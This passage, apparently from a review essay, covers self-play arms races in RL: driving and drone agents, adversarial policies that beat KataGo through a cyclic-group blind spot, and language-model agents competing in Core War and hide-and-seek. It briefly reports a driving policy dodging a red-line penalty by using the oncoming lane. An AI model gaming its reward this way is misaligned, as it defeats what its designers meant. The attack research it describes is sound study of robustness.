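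This may be because the number of possible states grows quickly as more measurements are used to describe them. Baker and colleagues divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so two measurements allow up to 900 combinations and four allow up to 810,000. With a long description, almost every state is new, and an agent can collect the bonus for reaching new states without doing anything a person would find interesting.

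OpenAI concludes that competition will scale better as environments become larger and more complex. The experiment supports the narrower claim that hide-and-seek agents could learn to build forts from the full observations, while agents rewarded for novelty did little with the boxes until someone chose which measurements mattered.

But only the description of the arena became more complex, not the arena itself, and the number of agents also changed, from one to between one and three. Movement is also a crude measure of skill. Competition has trouble with scale too. In the food variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders stopped building the large fort once the food area became too wide. A fair test would train both kinds of agent in a series of increasingly complex arenas and then give them the same tasks. On the five tasks Baker and colleagues used, competition had only a small advantage.

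### Self-play driving

Self-play has produced much stronger transfer in simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a single policy at Apple to control every road user in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 in each world. The policy trained without any human driving data, covering 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

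Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy without further training on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, the last two of which recreate situations recorded on real roads. The policy beat the best previous program on each benchmark, even though each of those programs was specialized for its benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions avoidable.

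The CARLA results are the weakest evidence of transfer, because the training roads were variants of CARLA's maps. The policy also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but this was in Gigaflow, among copies of the same policy that were all set to prioritise safety. Driving is also not much of an arms race, because a collision is bad for both cars. The agents mostly gain by keeping out of each other's way, so the results are better evidence for self-play than for rivalry.

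Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with less computing power, on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On CARLA's standard test routes, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

Of the two policies, the one with the higher completion rate hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points in other ways, especially at red lights and stop signs. In training, a car was penalized for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. The gap in scores has no single explanation because so many things differed from Gigaflow, including the maps, the networks and the amount of experience.

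### From simulation to real robots

Moving a robot from simulation to the real world is another kind of transfer, in which the game stays the same but the physics changes. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones entirely in simulation and then flew them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. During training, the learner raced past versions of itself three quarters of the time. Its other opponents came from a fixed group of 20 other policies, including some that had trained alone and ignored their rivals.

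In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. When he raced three drones, they averaged 92% and he averaged 58%. The drones were also faster when flying alone, taking 16.1 seconds for three laps against his 17.1. However, they had the large advantage of a motion-capture system that gave them every competitor's position, while Schaepper flew by the video from his drone's camera.

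Pasumarti and colleagues found that the speed of drones trained to win races differed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 for drones trained alone to make progress along the track. Each real-world match-up had only three races. To separate the effect of the opponent from that of the reward, they also trained a lone drone in simulation with nearly the same reward as the racers. It never completed a three-lap run on the harder track with obstacles, so training against an opponent contributed something there beyond the reward.

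Ground robots have needed extra help to transfer skills from simulation to the real world. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot cars for a competitive game and a cooperative task. They improved real-world performance by 20% using out-of-distribution state initialisation, which, as its name suggests, starts training from situations the robots would not normally reach.

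### Breadth and resemblance

One likely reason the drivers and drones did so much better than the hide-and-seek agents is that they trained in a wider range of conditions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) isolates this factor by training driving policies on different numbers of maps. The table shows how each policy performed among cars controlled by a simple rule-based model.

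| Training maps | Score (out of 1) | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 3.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first 1,000 maps. Adding half an hour of human driving to the ten-map training raised the score to 0.43, less than self-play alone achieved with 100 maps.

Variety in training opponents also matters. Geles and colleagues trained groups of four drones together, and the drones avoided one another almost perfectly, each taking its own line around the track. When each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Policies trained against the mixed group completed about 90% with four drones, the number they had trained with, but only 56% with eight. Ramachandran and colleagues likewise found that training their table-game robot against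 only its best past opponent was unstable, and attributed this to a lack of variety.

Hide-and-seek also had varied layouts and team sizes, but its agents always had the same two goals. In Gigaflow, each agent had its own destination, its own vehicle, from a bicycle to a truck, and its own balance between haste, comfort and obeying the rules. The policy had to separate how to drive from what a particular driver wanted, whereas the hide-and-seek agents never had to learn to move boxes for such varied purposes. Baker and colleagues had suggested that agents would develop more general skills if they had to use them in more contexts.

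The other likely reason is that the successful tests resembled the training game. On the benchmarks, a Gigaflow car still had to reach a destination without hitting anything, and Geles and colleagues' drones still had to race. Even Bansal and colleagues' sumo agents, which stayed upright in wind, had been shoved during training. The hide-and-seek agents also coped with small changes to the game. Without retraining, the hiders' reward fell only gradually with up to six hiders instead of three, or up to four ramps instead of two. But the seekers faced the same unfamiliar arenas, so the hiders' reward may have held up partly because both sides played worse.

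How much self-play appears to help also depends on how closely the test resembles training. *DriveZero* (2026), a report on a driving system from Xiaomi, describes training in which the learner can also control some of the surrounding cars. Xiaomi uses the policy trained this way in real vehicles because it has practiced with traffic that reacts more naturally. On the nuPlan benchmark, the benefit was small. Xiaomi attributes this to the benchmark's background cars, which follow simple rules, so skill in dealing with other drivers adds little to the score.

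Sisask and colleagues' cars show how closely learned skills can follow the demands of training. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of encounters. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other, which was rewarded, but nothing in the training had required them to learn who has right of way.

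## Does an arms race produce agents that new opponents cannot beat?

Some of Nolfi and Floreano's robots improved against their past opponents but still lost easily to new ones that had evolved only to beat them. In reinforcement learning, researchers call a policy trained only to beat one frozen agent an adversarial policy, or attacker. The attacker learns an easier problem than an agent in self-play, because its opponent never changes and it can ignore any part of the game that does not help beat it.

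*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Adam Gleave and colleagues with introducing adversarial policies. In 2019, Gleave's team attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained to compete. The attackers won by behaving strangely rather than playing well. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the attacker lay on the ground in odd positions instead of blocking the way, and the runner often fell over. But these humanoids played below human level, so a stronger agent might have withstood such attacks.

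### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger target, the Go program KataGo, which learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search tries possible continuations. With 4,096 search steps per move, called visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

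The attackers learned much as KataGo did, with two differences. They trained only on their own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and during search they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They could run that network but had no access to its weights. Wang and colleagues started the attackers against early versions of KataGo so that they wouldn't lose every game. Once the attackers were winning often enough, they faced later versions and KataGo was allowed more search.

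One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker against the repaired program. This attacker found a weakness unrelated to passing.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring, which usually wins the attacker the game. A human player could easily prevent this by capturing the small group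 inside the ring first.

This "cyclic" attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never played before.

People can use the trick too. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo predicted that it would win until a move or two before the capture. A mid-level amateur also reported using the weakness, according to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

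The attacker beats KataGo at Go but loses to amateurs. This forms a cycle, because KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture implies that such cycles should become rare near the top. The picture can still hold if height means closeness to perfect play, but then KataGo is well below the top.

### Repairing the weakness by hand

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions containing cyclic groups. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that attacker further against a defended network, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took only 8% as much computing as the defence.

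The attacker's win rate depends on how much KataGo searches. The table compares four KataGo networks at 4,096 visits, each playing an attacker trained to beat it or a closely related network.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on cyclic positions | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
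| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The attackers also differed, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the defence made KataGo worse. But an extra year of defensive training did not remove the vulnerability. Even at 65,536 visits, the last attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network.

Wu's repairs worked against each attack he knew about. In February 2024 he added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attackers to KataGo's training data. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The other had won 91% of games at 512 visits, but now won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the May network in 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training.

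The attacker that fell from 91% to nothing exploited superko, a rule that forbids a player to recreate an earlier board position, rather than a ring. KataGo would give away two stones for no good reason and then need to capture one back, but superko made that capture illegal. One of the attacker's lost groups then came back to life. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, he suggests that the network overgeneralised because the exact form of the rule almost never matters.

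### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also staged an arms race. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds.

In each round, the defender continued training from its previous version. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Once its results stopped improving, Tseng and colleagues froze it and trained the attacker against it. They stopped training the attacker when it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget.

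At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, though rarely all of them. With at least 16 visits, defenders typically beat all the earlier attackers too. Tseng and colleagues had not planned it, but the defenders' training data still contained games from every previous round, so they kept practising against old attackers, much as they would with an opponent pool. The attackers lost their old data within a round, but their new strategies still worked against earlier defenders.

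The ninth attacker tested the ninth defender, since no defender had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the first eight defenders. Both still ended up capturing rings, although one left many of its own stones a single move from capture (in "atari") and the other began by passing for several moves.

| Opponent of the ninth defender | Defender's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, relative to the defender's |
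|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

In the last row, the ninth defender lost about two thirds of its games to the program it had started from, so the nine rounds of defensive training had weakened its ordinary play. Go does not require a trade-off between strength and robustness, since perfect play would have both, but the training method apparently produced one.

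### A network that can compare distant points

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of each point mainly from the points around it. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues used self-play alone to train a Go program with a vision transformer, which uses attention to compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

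A cyclic attacker adapted to this program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The adaptation took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the program itself. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, which is a high rate for a player that amateurs can beat. The weakness therefore does not depend on having a convolutional network, although such a network may make it worse.

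Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found some support for that last possibility. They trained a convolutional network and a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. In positions from 24 games that the cyclic attacker had played, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But nobody had trained an attacker specifically against the mixed network, and KataGo's defended versions had also done well until someone trained an attacker against them.

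### Beating old attackers without being hard to beat

The ninth defender was still easy to exploit, even though the nine rounds looked like steady progress in matches between saved versions. In those matches, later attackers and defenders beat earlier versions of their opponents, and the results showed no cycling on either side.

With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a game value of 0, a defender's exploitability is at least 2w − 1 if an opponent wins a fraction w of its games against it. The stalling attacker wins 91% of its games against the ninth defender at 512 visits, so that defender's exploitability is at least 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. An old attacker that wins 3% averages −0.94, which reveals no weakness.

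But exploitability does not distinguish a blind spot from ordinary weakness. At 4,096 visits, the ninth attacker earns 0.18 against the ninth defender, while the original KataGo earns 0.32 because it is better at Go. At 65,536 visits, the ninth attacker loses more often than it wins, so its result sets no lower bound on exploitability above zero. Its wins still expose a serious flaw in the defender, because a good player should hardly ever lose to such a crude strategy.

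Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask whether a program loses through blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid. All their defences failed by that standard, because an amateur can respond correctly to these attacks almost every time.

The experiment also shows how easily a researcher could declare success too early. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they trained against, so if the experiment had ended after eight rounds, the eighth defender would have seemed fairly robust. But the ninth attacker beat every defender, including the eighth. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had probably got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked.

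### Why the defences did not generalise

The weakness may persist because self-play rarely produces rings. Misjudging a ring hurts a program only if its opponent captures the ring, and an opponent that also misjudges rings has little reason to try. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because programs with both kinds of network learned that way and had the weakness.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and was still vulnerable, which suggests that the cause is broader than self-play. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the problem may be a lack of examples in the training data. This is hard to fix with more self-play, which produces few additional examples.

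But a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the defended networks were trained on many rings and still failed on new ones. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that may mislead the networks. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, but an eye can be false, meaning it will not last. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail in a ring, because the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the rest of the ring. Wu says people can find this confusing too, but usually understand it after a few examples.

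The networks seem to need examples of each kind of ring. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists about ten ways rings can differ, such as their size, whether they have an eye, and whether the group inside is safe. With only two possibilities for each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ring. He expects any one attacker to find one or two of them and then stop searching, since it already wins. Nine attackers would therefore cover only a small fraction of them. Tseng and colleagues likewise saw attackers change the size and shape of the group inside the ring from round to round. These changes made no difference to a human player but were enough to beat the defender.

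The defenders may still have been beatable because there were so few rounds. Training all nine defenders took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against enough different attacks may protect it completely, if researchers can find a way to produce those attacks with less compute. But it is hard to tell from nine rounds how many would be enough. The defenders may also have learned less in the later rounds, because several of the attackers they faced were weak.

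More rounds of the same kind would help only if the attackers kept finding new variants. Each attacker started from the previous one, which probably kept them similar. A more varied population, such as one built by PSRO, might discover rings by itself and remove the weakness through training. Tseng and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while it is under attack. In their tests, the attacker could practise for hundreds of GPU-days against an opponent that never adapted, although a defender typically needed only 8 to 85 GPU-days to learn a counter.

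### Did the attacks become more expensive?

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker went on to win 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, but the two new attackers won 4% and 5% against the ninth defender, and both had stopped improving by then. The defence provides protection if the defender can use a lot of search and its opponent has never played against its earlier versions.

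The defence may have achieved very little at low search. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had needed more GPU-days to reach that point against undefended KataGo.

The failures at high search are also hard to interpret. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attacker that seems stuck may still improve with more training. The ninth attacker found weaknesses in the ninth defender at 65,536 visits, even though the attacker had trained only against opponents using up to 512. It may have succeeded because it had a better starting point or because it trained for longer.

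The failure of two attackers is weak evidence that an agent is robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how much the choice of attacker can matter, although its attackers do not play as opponents. It tested six defences against 432 configurations of the same attack and found that the configurations that worked best against one defence often failed against others. Researchers therefore have to tune their attackers to an agent before calling it robust.

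More search also helps less than one might expect. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needs a larger increase in search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself, even though the attackers play crudely.

### Results from other games

Self-play sometimes leaves agents with smaller weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and then trained new opponents against frozen versions of it. The opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, and less and less against later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. Solly therefore became harder to exploit by this method, but the opponents used a small network and a standard learning method, so stronger ones might have found more weaknesses.

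Varied opponents seem to help as well. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies for the fighting game Street Fighter were usually harder to exploit when trained with league training or PSRO than with single-player training. A newly trained opponent could still beat policies from every method tested.

Many reports of superhuman play measure how well an agent does against existing opponents, not whether a new opponent could beat it. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. It ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players apparently found no reliable way to beat it in 256 games. That is stronger evidence of robustness than a handful of games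 would be, but KataGo also had an excellent record against people before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat it.

### KataGo today

KataGo remains stronger than any human in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time in their 2026 match to make it roughly even.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The network can still misjudge some large rings with unusual combinations of features, and nobody knows how to make it reliable on all large rings.

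KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. There seems to be no published attempt to train a cyclic attacker against them. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker, so its failure does not show that these networks would also fail, but it is a good reason to test them before assuming that the new design has fixed the problem.

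## What do arms races between language-model agents look like?

Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned everything about their game by playing it. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, so it has information about ramps, barricades and ambushes before its first game.

A language model can propose a long sequence of movements at once, which removes much of the slow search that held up the 2019 hide-and-seek agents. Those seekers had to find such a sequence by chance before a ramp earned them any reward. A language model can also make much larger changes in one step, because it can discard a program and write a completely different one, while PPO limits how far each update can move a policy.

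A pretrained agent may also anticipate an attack. In the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, hiders gained nothing by locking the ramps away until seekers started climbing them. A hider pretrained on text about how ramps are used might lock them in its first game. The arms race can then skip stages, and a new behaviour need not be a response to anything the opponent has done.

Many of these agents adapt without changes to the model's weights. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) and *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), language models wrote programs that competed. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models edited their own programs between matches, and the hide-and-seek agents in *AgentGarten* kept written notes. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train the model itself.

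| Source | Game | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Core War | Short assembly programs | Evolutionary search |
| Dharna and colleagues | Pursuit and evasion | Python programs | Repeated rewriting, in some versions with an evolutionary archive |
| Yang and colleagues | Six programming games | Code and notes | The model edits its own files |
| *AgentGarten* | Hide-and-seek | Written notes | The model reviews each round |
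| Liu and colleagues | Tic-tac-toe, poker, negotiation | The model's weights | Reinforcement learning |

### Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is typically a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins.

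Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. A process stops if it runs a DAT instruction, which marks plain data, so some warriors scatter DATs through the memory. Others copy themselves to many places, or scan for their opponent before attacking. A warrior can also start extra processes, and its opponents then have to stop them all.

Kumar and colleagues started each run of their main experiment with one human-written warrior. They evolved a second warrior to beat it, then a third to do well in a memory shared with the first two, and so on, leaving the earlier warriors unchanged.

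In a battle between N warriors that lasts T time steps, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally. Suppose one of two warriors kills the other halfway through. Each gets half a point for the first half, and the winner gets a full point for the second, so the final score is 1.5 to 0.5. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving longer and by killing its opponents earlier.

Within each round, the search used MAP-Elites, a method that preserves many kinds of program instead of only the current best. It sorts warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. The search repeats four steps:

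1. Pick a warrior from the grid at random.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, modify it.
3. Run the new warrior in battles against the earlier champions.
4. Keep it if its cell in the grid is empty or if it scores higher than the warrior already there.

A mediocre warrior can survive in its own cell and later lead to a strong warrior. When Kumar and colleagues put every warrior in the same cell, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

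The language model received a manual for the programming language and one warrior program to improve, but no battle results, so selection adapted the warriors to their opponents. The model's role was to suggest sensible changes, which matters because most random changes to a program break it.

### Specialists, generalists and cycles

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. The first figure is so high partly because the search produced a specialist for each human warrior. Like the attackers that beat KataGo, each specialist had adapted to one fixed opponent.

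The researchers then ran the full series of rounds 96 times, starting from a different human warrior each time. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied one-on-one without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the best warriors beat or tied 84.5% of the 317 human warriors.

Later rounds also benefited from more search, because each one started with all the earlier champions in its grid. Researchers could measure how much the changing opponents contributed by running the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent and comparing the results.

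The champions of separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by the champions' scores against each human warrior. This weak convergence appeared in the statistics for all 96 runs together but not in every run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Two warriors with similar scores may still use different tactics.

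Champions also changed less from round to round, partly because of the method. By the tenth round, the newest opponent is only one of ten, so adding it changes the task less than adding the second opponent did.

The warriors' code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues compared programs by converting their text into lists of numbers, which could miss that two differently written programs do the same thing. The lists do contain some information about how a program performs, since a linear model could predict a little under half of the variation in generality from them.

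When each new warrior had to face the ten most recent champions instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%. This agrees with earlier evidence for opponent pools. Yet generality rose even when warriors faced only the latest champion, so a series of warriors can contain many cycles and still get better against opponents outside it.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) use a language model to evolve search programs for many games against a single frozen champion. When progress levels off, they replace the champion with the best new program. They expect this to remove weaknesses steadily, but the cycles in Core War are a reason to test new champions against old ones too.

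### Hide-and-seek with written notes

*AgentGarten* revisits hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hider prepares the scene, then the seeker takes its turn. The agents receive first-person images rather than a list of objects, and they act by submitting short Python programs. A video model generates the images from the simulator's geometry.

Each role has a playbook, a collection of short notes that starts empty. After every round of five games, the model reviews that role's programs and images, looks for failures and adds lessons for the next round. In the one run described, hiders had used panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). One seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

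In 2019, shelters took about 25 million games to appear and ramp use about 100 million. These counts are over a million times higher than the new ones, but the ratio doesn't show how much faster the new agents learn, because the counts measure different things. The 2019 agents had to learn everything during those games, including how to move. GPT-6 Astra had already learned about tools and walls from its training data, which the game count leaves out. The rules and the agents' observations also differed. *AgentGarten* warns against treating the figures as a ratio of efficiency, although its abstract contrasts four rounds with millions.

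The reported behaviours include no defence against ramps, such as locking them or taking them away, so the run repeats at most the first three of the six stages from 2019. There are no win rates to show whether either side gained an advantage. It is unclear whether the shelters led the seekers to use ramps, since a model with general knowledge of ramps might try one at any wall. Running the same seekers against hiders that never build would help settle this.

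Written lessons can also mislead an agent. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory in new text-based games. With one model, Kimi K3, complete records of earlier attempts worked better than any method that turned them into lessons or rules. With Claude Opus 5, the results were mixed. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, the model wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

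In an arms race, a correct lesson can go out of date when opponents change their strategy. For example, a note that seekers never climb stops being useful once they start climbing.

### Pursuit and evasion in code

Dharna and colleagues used a game of tag on an endless plane. The pursuer is faster than the evader but cannot turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader.

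In the simplest version of the method, GPT-4o receives both sides' programs and the results of their matches, then rewrites the evader. It does the same for the pursuer, and the process repeats until each side has had 250 programs. Another version keeps an archive for each side. It adds a new program if it differs in kind from those already there. Otherwise, it compares the new program with the most similar one in the archive and keeps the better of the two.

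The programs varied widely. Some pursuers used statistical methods to predict where the evader would go, and others searched through possible future moves. The best pursuers used search, while the best evaders simply estimated where the pursuer was heading and moved away. A neural network would usually need many small updates to change from one of these strategies to another, and might play badly during the change.

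The best evolved pursuers did at least as well as human-written ones, but their opponents may not have contributed much. As a control, Dharna and colleagues gave the model its previous program and asked for a new one without showing it any results. The best pursuer from this control also outperformed two human-written pursuers, although the control's evaders were weak. The differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good solutions from textbooks and public code.

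*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) combines this approach with PSRO. A language model replaces the reinforcement-learning algorithm and writes a program as the best response to a mixture of earlier programs. People can read the counter-strategy in the code, whereas they would have to infer a neural network's strategy from how it plays.

### Do the models respond to their opponents?

In principle, a language model could study its rival's games and design a counter. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight models from 2025 in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds. Between rounds, each model received logs of the latest matches and could edit its program. Its only memory of earlier rounds was what it had written in its files.

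The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won 71% of its rounds, but fewer than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to rethink a failing strategy, but the low recovery rate is only weak evidence of this, because a loss also makes it more likely that the opponent is strong. A model that always beat half its rivals and never beat the others would win 50% of its rounds and never recover from a loss.

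In some Core War tournaments, the models could also read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 did so in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Reading the code may still have helped, because both players had access to it and an equal benefit to each would have left their win rates unchanged.

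The models' work between rounds is more direct evidence. They often invented explanations for their losses or changed their code without testing whether the change helped. Newer models are much better programmers, so these results may already be out of date.

### Training the model through games

Liu and colleagues trained one language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. The model writes out its reasoning and then its move. It receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and training makes the reasoning and moves it wrote in winning games more likely.

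The two roles may not have equal chances, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the average result for that role in that game:

advantage = result − average result for the role.

If the first player averages +0.3, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

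Throughout training, the model won between 50% and 53% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The win rate of a model trained only against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret the steady rate as a sign that the first model kept learning, and the rising rate as a sign that the second learned to exploit its opponent. The win rates alone are not enough to support either interpretation, since self-play can keep the rate near 50% without any progress, and real improvement would also raise the rate against a fixed opponent.

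Tests against another opponent are more informative. Across six types of game, three of them not used in training, the model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% before self-play training to 59.5% afterwards. But a model with ordinary training in following instructions, and no self-play, won 57.6%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from simply learning to follow a game's rules. At tic-tac-toe, the untrained model had done worse than a player choosing moves at random.

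The training also helped outside games. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. For a model that had already trained on reasoning problems, self-play added 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues tracked habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one by one, rather than moves and countermoves, so their study is better evidence that self-play improves reasoning than that it produces a strategy arms race.

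Language models can also get stuck in self-play. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which the reward rose during training while the win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 opponent collapsed. The matches had started to end in nearly the same way, which left little variation to learn from. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports cycling when one model sets problems for another to solve. Each batch is varied, but the same kinds of problems return in later batches.

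### Discovery or recall?

GPT-6 Astra's shelters and ramp attacks do not count as discoveries, even if they were new in the game, because the model's training data very probably includes descriptions of the 2019 experiment. The agents still had to work out how to execute them using only images.

The Core War results are harder to explain by recall. Without any search, a warrior written by the language model beat only 1.7% of human warriors on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts produced a set of warriors that together beat 22.1%, while the set produced by evolution beat 89.1%. But evolution had 1,000 steps for each opponent, so a fairer control would choose from 1,000 separate attempts. One evolved warrior also combines two tactics that people already used, copying itself and dropping bombs.

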